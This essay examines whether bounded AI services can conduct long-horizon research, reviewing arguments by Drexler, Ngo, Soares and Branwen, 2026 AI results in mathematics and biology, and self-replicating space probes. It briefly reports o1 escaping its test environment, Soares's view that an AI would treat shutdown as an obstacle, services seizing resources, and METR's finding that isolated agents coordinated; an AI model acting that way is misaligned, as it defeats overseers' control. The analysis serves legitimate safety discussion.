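Ngo asked what a bounded service would do if seizing resources would help it before its deadline. Shah answered that it would seize them, and that the hope is that it never gets the chance. That hope depends on the service's surroundings, and it weakens as services get faster, because a faster service can do more before the deadline. A time limit therefore reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

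### Persistence and wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the difficulty comes from long tasks themselves. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), he observes that the AI of the time was bad at long tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects, and didn't seem to want anything much. He argues that these are more or less the same fact.

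Soares uses "wanting" to mean only a pattern of behaviour: a system keeps steering back towards some outcome despite obstacles. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense, since it finds a way to win however its opponent moves. Soares argues that the real world is large and surprising, so plans keep running into obstacles, and a system that can finish a long project probably has to be good at overcoming obstacles in general and returning to its target afterwards. He adds that the target may not be the one its developers intended, and that a developer's attempt to shut the system down would be another obstacle to overcome.

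*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a later statement of this view. It claims that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The task was bounded, but o1 still went outside the limits its testers had set. This is bad news for the safety of services, but it is weaker evidence about long research projects, because persistence within one task doesn't require a goal that outlasts the task.

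*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes an attempt to measure such traits. The researchers suspected that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before reliable performance on long tasks, so they built simple tests for these traits and compared the results with scores on the programming test SWE-bench. A test of adaptability borrowed from developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. The results are preliminary, and the correlations could be high just because better models tend to be better at everything. The results fit Soares's idea that long tasks require adaptability, but they don't help to decide whether a single system has to provide it.

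Steven Byrnes, in a critical review of Soares's essay, accepts the connection and calls it obvious. An investor who complains that AI can't yet run a company by itself has noticed the same thing as someone who is relieved that it can't. But Byrnes objects that Soares never engages with the standard responses. An AI, like a person, could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and could give integrity priority when the two conflict. People could also decline to build AIs that pursue long projects on their own, and keep humans in the loop.

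Soares's argument also leaves open whether the steering happens within one agent or is spread across several. His example of a long task is writing a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. A novelist can manage foreshadowing by deciding on the ending, writing it down and checking each chapter against it, and a different person could do each of these jobs. The Apollo programme kept steering towards the Moon after a fire killed three astronauts, so by Soares's definition the programme wanted to get there. But its target was set out in plans and budgets, and NASA cancelled the last three landings when money ran short. A pool of services could pursue a target just as persistently while people outside it could still change that target.

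This reply is incomplete, because institutions do fight for their own survival. Drexler's 2023 update allows that convergent instrumental goals will still tend to emerge in whole systems of services as "tropisms", by which he means tendencies like a plant's growth towards light. If so, a pool of services that is very good at finishing long projects may become harder to redirect, and people would have to keep working against that. Soares has given a reason to expect long research to produce something agent-like at some level of the system, but not much reason to think it must be inside one machine.

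### Choosing what to learn

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes a different argument, that agents learn better. The tools he describes only answer questions, and humans approve and carry out every action. He thinks agents will be more intelligent than such tools as well as more useful, because acting and learning help each other. A system that can choose its actions can decide which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which data to train on, what experiment to run next and how to redesign itself.

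A toy problem shows how much a program can gain by choosing its own examples. The program must locate an unknown threshold between 0 and 1, and a teacher will tell it whether any given number is above or below the threshold. With randomly chosen examples, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them to locate the threshold to within ε, or about a thousand for an accuracy of 0.001. If it picks its own examples, it can halve the remaining gap each time and needs only about log₂(1/ε), or ten. Branwen's larger example is AlphaGo. Predicting the moves in human games made it about as good as a professional, and it became superhuman only by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game had contained.

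He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. An agent can always choose not to act and just answer questions, as a tool does, and it can do better where actions help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless. Branwen admits that agents are harder to build, need more computation to train and sometimes need more data.

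This is a strong case against research in which a human picks every experiment, but a weak one against Drexler's services, because they are allowed to act. A program that chooses its next ten examples, finds the threshold and stops has done a bounded task, and so has a service that spends a month choosing and running its own experiments on an alloy. Branwen did underestimate how much tools could learn without acting. As Drexler points out in his update, language models acquired broad knowledge and skills mostly by predicting text that people had already written, with little or no learning through action. But Branwen's point about choosing experiments still holds for discoveries that nobody has written about, and research services will need the freedom to choose their own experiments.

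Branwen's economic argument is harder to answer. If people take up a fraction *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. This is a form of Amdahl's law from computer engineering. Branwen applies it to a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, so a faster program can at most halve the delay. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because humans on the opposing team made mistakes, sometimes by clicking the wrong square.

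Drexler accepts that speed will push people to hand over "tactical" decisions, such as trades and missile defence. He thinks strategy is different, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people usually have time to choose among them. For example, American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, although it provides for very fast responses. In research, human deliberation would at first be a small constraint. If directors deliberate for one month in a ten-year programme, *h* is 1/120, and services could still make the programme up to 120 times faster. As the programme approaches that limit, the directors' month takes up nearly all the remaining time, and removing the directors starts to look attractive. Competition might then lead agents to displace services, but that is a separate question from whether services can do the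 research.

### Impossible or only expensive

The critics mostly question whether divided services could compete with a unified agent. Ngo calls divided systems uncompetitive, and he expects his disagreement with Drexler about the overseer to come down to how competitive a divided one would be. Branwen writes about performance and market pressure. Inefficiency would slow services down and help anyone who builds an agent instead, but it wouldn't put any technology out of reach. That would happen only if the technology required research that no set of bounded services could do. Soares comes closest to claiming this. He calls success at long tasks without wanting a contradiction, "or at least an extreme surprise", but his argument allows the wanting to belong to a whole organisation.

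Errors at the handovers could still turn a high cost into a practical impossibility. Suppose that a project has 1,000 handovers and each has a 1% chance of introducing a fatal mistake. If nobody checks anything, the chance that the project succeeds is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about 1 in 23,000. If critics catch every mistake and the services redo the faulty step, the project needs about 1,010 steps instead of 1,000. Checking turns near-certain failure into a delay of 1%. A unified agent that makes mistakes over a thousand steps faces the same arithmetic, so it needs checks as well.

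Real critics will miss some mistakes. If they miss one in ten, the project has about a 36% chance of success, and a civilisation that can recognise failure at the end and start again will need about three attempts on average. If they miss half, because they share the designers' blind spots, it will need about 150. Services built on the same few foundation models could therefore need a very large number of attempts to complete long chains of reasoning. Physical tests along the way help a lot, since running an engine on a test stand can expose flaws that the models miss.

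Larger projects require more coordination among services. If each of 1,000 services has to consult every other one, 499,500 pairs must communicate. If each reports to a single coordinator, there are only 1,000 links, but the coordinator has to understand a great deal, which brings back Ngo's worry about the overseer. Either number is finite, and a patient civilisation could manage both arrangements. More time and resources would not help the services correct a mistake that no critic, proof or experiment would ever reveal, but a unified agent could not correct it either.

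## What does AI-driven research show so far?

In 2026, AI systems did enough original research to test some of these arguments. The relevant details in each case are how bounded the work was, who set the goal, who checked the result, and whether one agent or many did it.

### Open problems in mathematics

AI-driven research has its strongest record in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The most famous of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it on November 20 with the company's internal Claude models.

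Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This suggests that AI is not mostly good at finding counterexamples, even though a fast machine can try many candidates.

OpenAI has published the most information about how its system found results in bulk. On October 6, it released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and says the model solved special cases of another 27%. Most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

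According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost \$100 to \$1,000. If the failed attempts cost about as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent about eleven times that for each problem on which the model succeeded, or at most about \$11,000, which is less than a mathematician's salary for a few months.

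This work was about as bounded as research can be. The agent received a question, worked on it for a few hours, returned a paper and stopped. Humans had set the goal, often decades earlier, by posing the problem. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that many people mocked that sentence, and in one sense mathematicians had asked for the work by publishing the questions. But choosing a question worth decades of effort is also part of research, and the October results don't show that AI can do it.

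Computers did much of the checking. For 42% of the problems, the release includes a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but this can be quick. For one of the biggest results, on the Riemann zeta function, the formal statement is nine lines long, while the paper that proves it is 199 pages. Within days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three other proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier.

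Some papers in the release build on others. Four cite the zeta function result, which shows that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been able to exclude only a thin, narrowing region. Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other papers in the release.

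Mathematics largely avoids the losses that Drexler's critics worry about when one service hands work to another. Whoever uses a theorem needs only its statement, and as djbinder points out, a theorem stays proven.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Some problems needed much more than three hours. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carried a \$1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody had known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, by developing a singularity in finite time. The company also published a formal version of the proof in Lean.

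According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, they worked 880,000 hours in total, or about a century for a single agent. Humans had chosen a fixed goal, and the work ended when the proof was complete, so the swarm was not a unified agent by the definition used here. But it wasn't much like Drexler's pool of competing specialists either, because the agents used an internal general-purpose model and all worked for one client on one proof.

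The result is also less clear evidence of what AI can do alone. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s \$1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes it as massive but "not without controversy". VentureBeat reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its system had benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex, its coding agent. If it did, the proof is just as correct, but a human may deserve part of the credit for the idea.

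In other cases, researchers have said plainly what humans contributed. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the least total length that connect every point in a network. It runs in time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices, a combination computer scientists had wanted for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

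OpenAI described a similar process for ten earlier results, in a passage thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Finding all ten solutions took about \$2,000 of computation. Humans then prepared the manuscripts with the same model's help, and the model afterwards formalised the arguments.

Here the AI had the idea, while the humans chose the problem, made sure the idea was right, and made sure other people could follow it. This is hard to reconcile with the usual picture of tool-limited research, in which a human has the idea and the AI does the legwork.

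These results support Drexler's view over that of critics who thought hard intellectual work would need an agent with open-ended goals. They support Aguirre's proposal much less, because the systems that found these proofs were among the strongest general models. None of these cases shows how far a narrow system built only for mathematics would get under the cap he proposes.

### Predicting proteins and searching DNA

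AlphaFold, a narrow system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, AlphaFold came far ahead of the other entrants in CASP, a contest to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The organisers could check each prediction simply by comparing it with the measurement.

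AlphaFold is a clear example of an AI service. It takes a protein's sequence and returns a predicted structure, with an estimate of how reliable each part is. DeepMind and its partners have since put more than 200 million predicted structures in a free database. Biologists now routinely look up proteins there to decide which experiment to do or to interpret a blurry measurement. They still have to choose the protein and find out what it does in a living cell.

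AlphaFold also depended on a lot of human work. It learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century and deposited in a shared archive. Few other questions in biology have an archive like that, so AlphaFold's success partly illustrates Reed's point that AI becomes good at what it has had a chance to practise.

In September 2026, Anthropic tried a much broader task, using about 950 agents running its Claude model to search DNA databases for 21 hours. The company said they had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. The task was less sharply defined than predicting a shape because it required some judgement about what counts as interesting. The search was still bounded, since it covered a fixed set of databases and had an end.

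A dispute over credit soon followed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them.

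If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents did a large search under human direction, which is useful but much less than an independent discovery. It was also unclear in early October what the enzyme system does. The agents may have found something important in 21 hours of computation, but biologists will have to make the enzymes and test them to find out, and 950 agents can't speed that up much without a laboratory.

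### Projects without a clear finish

Most research starts with a vaguer goal than proving a given theorem, so the researcher has to decide what would count as success. The best test of whether AI can do this is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). The study is part of CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project introduced in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. CRUX tests AI on long, messy, real-world tasks, with people examining a few attempts closely.

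Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for spreadsheet-like tables has shifted away from its training data. For each question, the researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, \$3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for running experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. The agent could start subagents and send its drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers gave it no hints about which approaches were promising.

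The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference referees would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation" because the agent works on the same question as a human study but cannot look up that study's answer.

Both papers failed, with the persona paper scoring 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. But the engineering went surprisingly well. The agents repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, though the researchers had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction on this point had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors noticed that the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own.

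The agents lacked judgement. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small tests, using hand-picked or artificial data, that could not have shown whether the ideas were sound. They then wrote papers about what hadn't worked. One of the human graders, Viet Nguyen, objected that a few failed signals don't show that no signal exists. Both agents finished with more than half of their \$3,000 unspent.

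Soares would probably recognise this behaviour, since the agents did not keep steering back towards a good answer when they met an obstacle. But they gave up within a few hours on a six-day task, so giving them a goal that outlasted the task would not obviously have helped.

The AI reviewers are the part of the experiment most relevant to Drexler's model, which relies heavily on services that criticise one another. In about 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When one outside reviewing tool gave some early drafts more favourable reviews, the agents gave those reviews too much weight.

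The criticism was often sound, but the agent that received it also decided whether to start again. Drexler would give that decision to somebody else. A human director, or a separate service that controlled the budget, might have read the first few rejections and sent the agent back to its better ideas. That seems a fairly easy fix, but the study didn't test it. It also didn't show that the AI reviewers could recognise good work, because they never had a good paper to review.

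Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. But the experiments took place in the summer, before most of the mathematical results, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models than either of these. The study is therefore better evidence about which part of research is hardest for AI than about the limits of the best models in December.

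### What larger numbers of agents add

Ramez Naam, a writer on technology and the future, doubts that putting a million agents on a problem would help much if one agent had failed at it. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) distinguishes speed from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to solve harder problems. He argues that more agents can get through many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He finds it hard to imagine even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

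The philosopher Toby Ord has made a more favourable estimate, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports. Ord treats a swarm as a way of buying more thinking. In his estimate, *n* agents do as well as a single agent that thinks for *m* times as long, where

$$m = n^{\lambda}.$$

If the agents never got in each other's way, λ would be 1. Ord finds that ten times as many agents are worth only three to five times as much thinking, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. In his example, four agents together used twice as much computation as one agent to reach the same performance but could finish in half the time.

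Applying this to the Navier–Stokes proof stretches Ord's estimate a long way, and assumes that a single agent could keep its train of thought for years. Going from one agent to 10,000 is four tenfold increases, so the swarm would have done between 3⁴ = 81 and 5⁴ = 625 times as much useful thinking as a single agent could do in 88 hours. One agent would then have needed between ten months and six years. If this is roughly right, the swarm saved a lot of time but wasted a lot of computation, and a single agent would still have reached the proof, only more slowly.

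Ord's estimate contradicts Naam less than it first seems to, because Naam thinks that longer thinking also has steeply diminishing returns. Even if a swarm is worth 625 times as much thinking, it may not be 625 times better at anything. Naam's doubt about the hardest problems looks weaker, because AI has now made repeated breakthroughs on some of the hardest problems in mathematics, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a month after his essay. He could fairly reply that he was writing about copies of the models available then, and that models have since improved.

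Most of October's results needed only one agent. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, similarly writes in his introduction that he isn't sure how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving at an impressive rate. This view fits Drexler's model, which centers on services that build better services and doesn't require a billion copies of the same one.

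The swarms do offer some evidence on Ngo's question of who holds the plan. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he had expected people would have to design how agents delegate and report to one another, much as they design a company, but that he was wrong and organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do." So coordination can be a service like any other, as Drexler predicted. But if agents organise themselves, nobody may clearly know which agent is doing what, and Drexler's safeguards depend on people knowing this. Drexler also held that developers could easily avoid collusion, which is harder to believe since METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated with one another.

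### The price of checking an answer

AI has done best where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a collection of mathematical challenges, includes unsolved problems chosen so that a program can test any proposed solution. The program Lean can check mathematical proofs more generally.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Suppose an attempt costs *g* to produce and *v* to check, and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed. If somebody has to check every attempt, the average cost of a success is

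$$\frac{g+v}{p}.$$

At \$500 per attempt and OpenAI's success rate of 9.3%, a success costs about \$5,400 if checking is nearly free. If an expert has to spend a week on each attempt, at \$5,000 a week, it costs about \$59,000. If the only check is a \$50 million test flight, a success costs more than \$500 million and the price of the AI hardly matters. In that situation, AI helps mainly by raising the success rate, *p*, for example by simulating a rocket well enough to discard most bad designs before anyone builds them.

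Much of the research still needed to reach technological maturity is likely to be expensive. Theorems alone don't produce working technology, and Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He still thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss them, because progress in mathematics eventually leads to progress in science and technology. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many things with them, some of them practical. But he adds that somebody has to understand the ideas first, unless people are happy to leave that to AI as well.

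## What technology does expansion into space require?

Checking an answer in spaceflight is expensive, so AI services may not speed it up as much as they have sped up mathematics. But people have described the goal in enough detail to show what technology is missing. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy humanity could still reach. They were writing about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is likely, and they used humanity as an example of what aliens could have done.

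The paper uses exploratory engineering, a method taken from Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology, to work out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. It assumes that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task a person can perform. The second assumption is very close to the hypothesis at the start of Drexler's argument. The paper is therefore not evidence that machines can run all of industry, but it does show how much energy, material and time expansion would take if they could.

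### From Mercury to other galaxies

The plan begins with machines mining Mercury and launching the material into orbit around the Sun, where other machines turn it into thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. The result is a Dyson sphere made of separate collectors, usually called a Dyson swarm. Half of Mercury's mass would cover a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun with iron half a millimetre thick, which is far thicker than a mirror needs to be.

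The first machines run on one square kilometre of solar panels. Each batch of collectors then powers the mining of the next, so the rate of mining grows exponentially. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material off Mercury, and that each batch takes five years to process and put in place. Dismantling Mercury would then take 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

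The swarm powers launchers, probably coilguns, which are long rows of electromagnets that pull a probe along. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the launchers are 50% efficient but don't say how long they would be. Even if a coilgun accelerated a probe at 10,000 times Earth's gravity, it would have to be about 140 million kilometres long, nearly the distance from the Earth to the Sun, to bring the probe to half the speed of light. Lasers or particle beams could push the probe without a barrel.

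The launchers stay at home, so a probe has to carry whatever it needs to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg call the part that must arrive in working order the replicator and give it a mass of 30 grams. If a rocket stops the probe from speed *v*, the ratio of its launch mass to the mass of the replicator is

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \exp\left(\frac{c}{u}\,\operatorname{artanh}\frac{v}{c}\right),$$

where *c* is the speed of light and *u* is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust. For their fission rocket, *u* is about 4% of light speed. Stopping from half the speed of light then takes a ratio of about a million, so a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of about 31 tonnes, which they round up to 35.

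Dust is the other danger on the way. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg leave the probes unshielded and send spares. The number of launches needed for one expected arrival is

$$R = e^{dA\rho},$$

where *d* is the distance, *A* is the probe's cross-section (they assume one square centimetre) and *ρ* is the density of dangerous grains. For the fastest probes and the most distant galaxies this comes to about 31, which they round up to 40. Slower probes need only two. There is much more dust inside the Milky Way than between galaxies, so they suggest that the fleet might have to start from a few staging points outside it.

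| Way of stopping | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

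The last column assumes that the swarm's entire output goes into the launches. The six hours in the paper's title come from the fusion case. Probes without a rocket rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which works only for the most distant galaxies.

The sunlight, orbits, magnetic launch, nuclear reactions and rocket equation in this plan are all known physics. Engineers have built solar panels, reactors and small coilguns, but nobody has built an automated mine on another planet, a factory that makes all its own parts, or a rocket that gets 90% of the available energy out of its uranium and then burns its own structure as exhaust. Physicists have made antimatter only in minute amounts. The 30-gram replicator is the most speculative item. Armstrong and Sandberg defend it by pointing to acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and grow into large trees using air,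 soil and sunlight.

They consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest points of the design. By the two formulas, halving the fission rocket's efficiency would raise the launch mass from 31 tonnes to about 9,600. With ten times as much dangerous dust, reaching each of the most distant galaxies with the fastest probes would take about 700 trillion launches instead of 31.

Armstrong and Sandberg repeat the calculation for a 500-tonne replicator, in case the small one is impossible. Powering the fission launches would then take 938 years of the swarm's output, which is still short by astronomical standards. But each fission probe would weigh over 500 million tonnes, and the fleet would need roughly 40,000 times as much uranium as they estimate Mercury contains. Fusion fuel is more plentiful, but the probes would still be enormous. In practice, sending probes to every reachable galaxy depends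 on very small replicators.

Reaching the nearest stars is much easier. At a tenth of light speed, the same formula gives a mass ratio of only about 13, so a 500-tonne replicator needs a probe of about 6,300 tonnes. If the rocket is half as efficient, the ratio rises to 36, which is still manageable. Collectors with about the area of Switzerland, at Mercury's distance from the Sun, could supply the launch energy in 17 months. At the same acceleration, a coilgun would still have to be more than four million kilometres long, so only a much richer civilisation than ours could build it, but it wouldn't need to dismantle a planet.

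### Machines that make their own parts

Both versions depend on self-replication. A NASA working group estimated that a 100-ton factory on the Moon would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells if it couldn't build more factories, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle.

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) still gives the most detailed design for a self-replicating probe. The probe flies to a nearby star at 12% of light speed and puts a 443-tonne "seed" on a small moon of a giant planet. The seed spends 500 years growing into a 346,000-tonne factory, which spends another 500 years building one new probe. Most of the probe's 10.7 million tonnes is fusion fuel that floating refineries collect from the giant planet's atmosphere. Growing the factory first is faster because the seed would take 390,000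 years to build a probe directly.

The growth this requires is 1.3% a year, slower than many national economies have managed. But Freitas warns that the paper is "not a set of blueprints". He estimated many of the masses by scaling up an earlier starship study, and the materials in the seed from annual US consumption. This is a reasonable way to check whether the quantities are absurd, but it leaves out most of the work of designing machines that can make one another.

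The NASA group also considered a 100-ton seed factory for the Moon. In an extract from its study, NSS's *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the group asks whether machines could perform every necessary function using lunar materials. Another chapter, *Feasibility*, calls a fully self-replicating factory "a tremendously complicated and difficult task".

By 2020, small spacecraft and 3D printing had made part of the problem easier. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) presents a design for a probe of under 100 kilograms that would mine asteroids and print its mechanical parts from a mixture of metal powder and binder. Borgue and Hein estimate that the probe could replicate about 70% of itself. Its chips, solar cells, lasers and optics would come from Earth, because the machines that make them are large, heavy and hard to copy. The probe would also have to stay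 in the solar system, since it runs on sunlight.

Replicating 70% is much less than 70% of the way to a self-replicating probe. If a machine can make a fraction *f* of its own mass, each tonne of imported parts allows it to build

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

tonnes of new machines. That is 3.3 tonnes at 70% and 100 tonnes at 99%, and in both cases growth stops when the imports run out. Partial replication could still be very useful near home, where Earth can send more chips. A factory at another star would have to make the last few per cent itself, and these are the hardest parts to make.

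Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, thinks the gap is nearly closed. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), he argues that a machine able to print electric motors and electronics could make nearly any other machine, since robots, drills and printers are mostly motors in different arrangements. To keep the list of materials short, he proposes vacuum tubes in place of silicon chips. His group had printed a working motor, although it still had wound wire coils and needed some assembly by hand. It had not yet printed the vacuum tubes.

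"Imminent" looks too optimistic given how slowly this work has gone. *Progress Towards a Lunar Self-Replicating Machine* (Ellery, 2015) already called the printable motor "the key". In an interview for Space.com's *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, Ellery expected a fully working printed motor within a few months. Ten years after the 2015 paper, Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues were still working on it in *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025). RepRap, a 3D printer, is probably the existing machine that comes closest to copying itself. It can print many of its own plastic parts but not its motors or electronics.

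Vacuum tubes also create a problem that Ellery doesn't resolve. He wants a highly intelligent probe, but current AI runs on chips with billions of transistors, and a computer made of printed vacuum tubes could hardly run it. The probe's computer may therefore be the hardest part to copy.

We know that industry can reproduce itself, because human industry as a whole makes every machine it uses. Engineers have to fit enough of it into a few hundred tonnes and get it to run without people. Much of this work suits AI services, which can search for simpler materials and processes and simulate the results. The services would also need many physical tests, but most could take place on the Moon or an asteroid, where a failure is easy to examine.

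### Copying errors, breakdowns and the empty sky

Some sceptics think replication would go wrong even if engineers got it to work once. According to Ellery, Kowald argued in 2015 that errors would build up over generations until the probes stopped working. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) makes a similar objection and adds that calling the probe "sufficiently advanced" doesn't help, since nobody knows whether such a probe is possible.

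Errors in the instructions seem manageable. Freitas's seed carries six read-only stores, each with a full description of the probe and the factory in about nine trillion bits. The computers compare two stores and consult a third if they disagree. Suppose that one bit in a billion goes bad before each copying. A single store would then pass on about 9,000 errors. With a majority vote among three stores, an error gets through only if two of them fail at the same place, and the expected number of errors is

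$$3 \times (10^{-9})^2 \times 9\times10^{12} \approx 0.00003.$$

Ellery estimates that 24 generations would be enough to fill the galaxy, so the total risk would still be below one in a thousand. The calculation assumes that the stores fail independently, but a burst of radiation could damage them all.

Physical wear is harder to handle, since a worn machine can make a bad bearing even from a perfect blueprint. Freitas includes robots that inspect what the others produce, as well as 7,700 maintenance robots for the factory. He allows for spare parts and repair shops weighing almost half as much as the factory. These figures come from a design study for a 50-year mission, so nobody knows whether they would hold for a thousand years.

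A probe to a nearby star would not have to last much longer than existing spacecraft. Freitas's probe would take about 50 years to arrive, and the Voyager spacecraft have already worked for more than 45. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so even at half the speed of light a probe would need five million years. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a probe can be inert for most of the trip, and that if its contents can survive a long flight between stars, they can probably survive a longer one between galaxies. That may be true of data stored in a block of diamond, but it is much less convincing for a rocket that has to start after five million years.

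The strongest evidence for the sceptics may be that we see no alien probes. Centauri Dreams describes a calculation by the astronomer David Kipping, in which probes spread at a tenth of light speed and the first set out 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. One launching civilisation for every 100 quadrillion stars would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that one explanation is a limit on what machines can automate, or on how far and how long they can travel and still work. But we would also see no probes if intelligent life were extremely rare, and we couldn't have evolved in a place that probes had already taken over. The absence of probes should make us somewhat less confident that expansion is feasible, but it doesn't show which step would fail.

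### Does a probe need an agent aboard?

The nearest star system is more than four light years away, so a probe there would wait almost nine years for a reply from Earth. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) point out that today's spacecraft stop and wait for orders when something unexpected happens, which wouldn't work at another star. They argue that any interstellar mission based on AI needs one or more agents. Borgue and Hein similarly think that running large mines and factories in space would require something like artificial general intelligence.

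Expansion into space requires autonomy, and probably intelligence as well. Armstrong and Sandberg describe Freitas's design as needing only "basic AI", but Freitas specifies much more. He bases his computers on those in the earlier starship study, which could alter their own operational goals and were capable of "lateral thinking and intuition", and he expects his to be at least ten times as complex.

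A probe can act alone for centuries and still have a bounded task. Its instructions might be to land on a suitable moon, build a factory from stored plans, build two probes and shut down. Because that task has an end, a system that performs it isn't a unified agent, however much intelligence it needs to find ore. Ellery suggests limiting the number of generations too, so that the chain of probes would also end.

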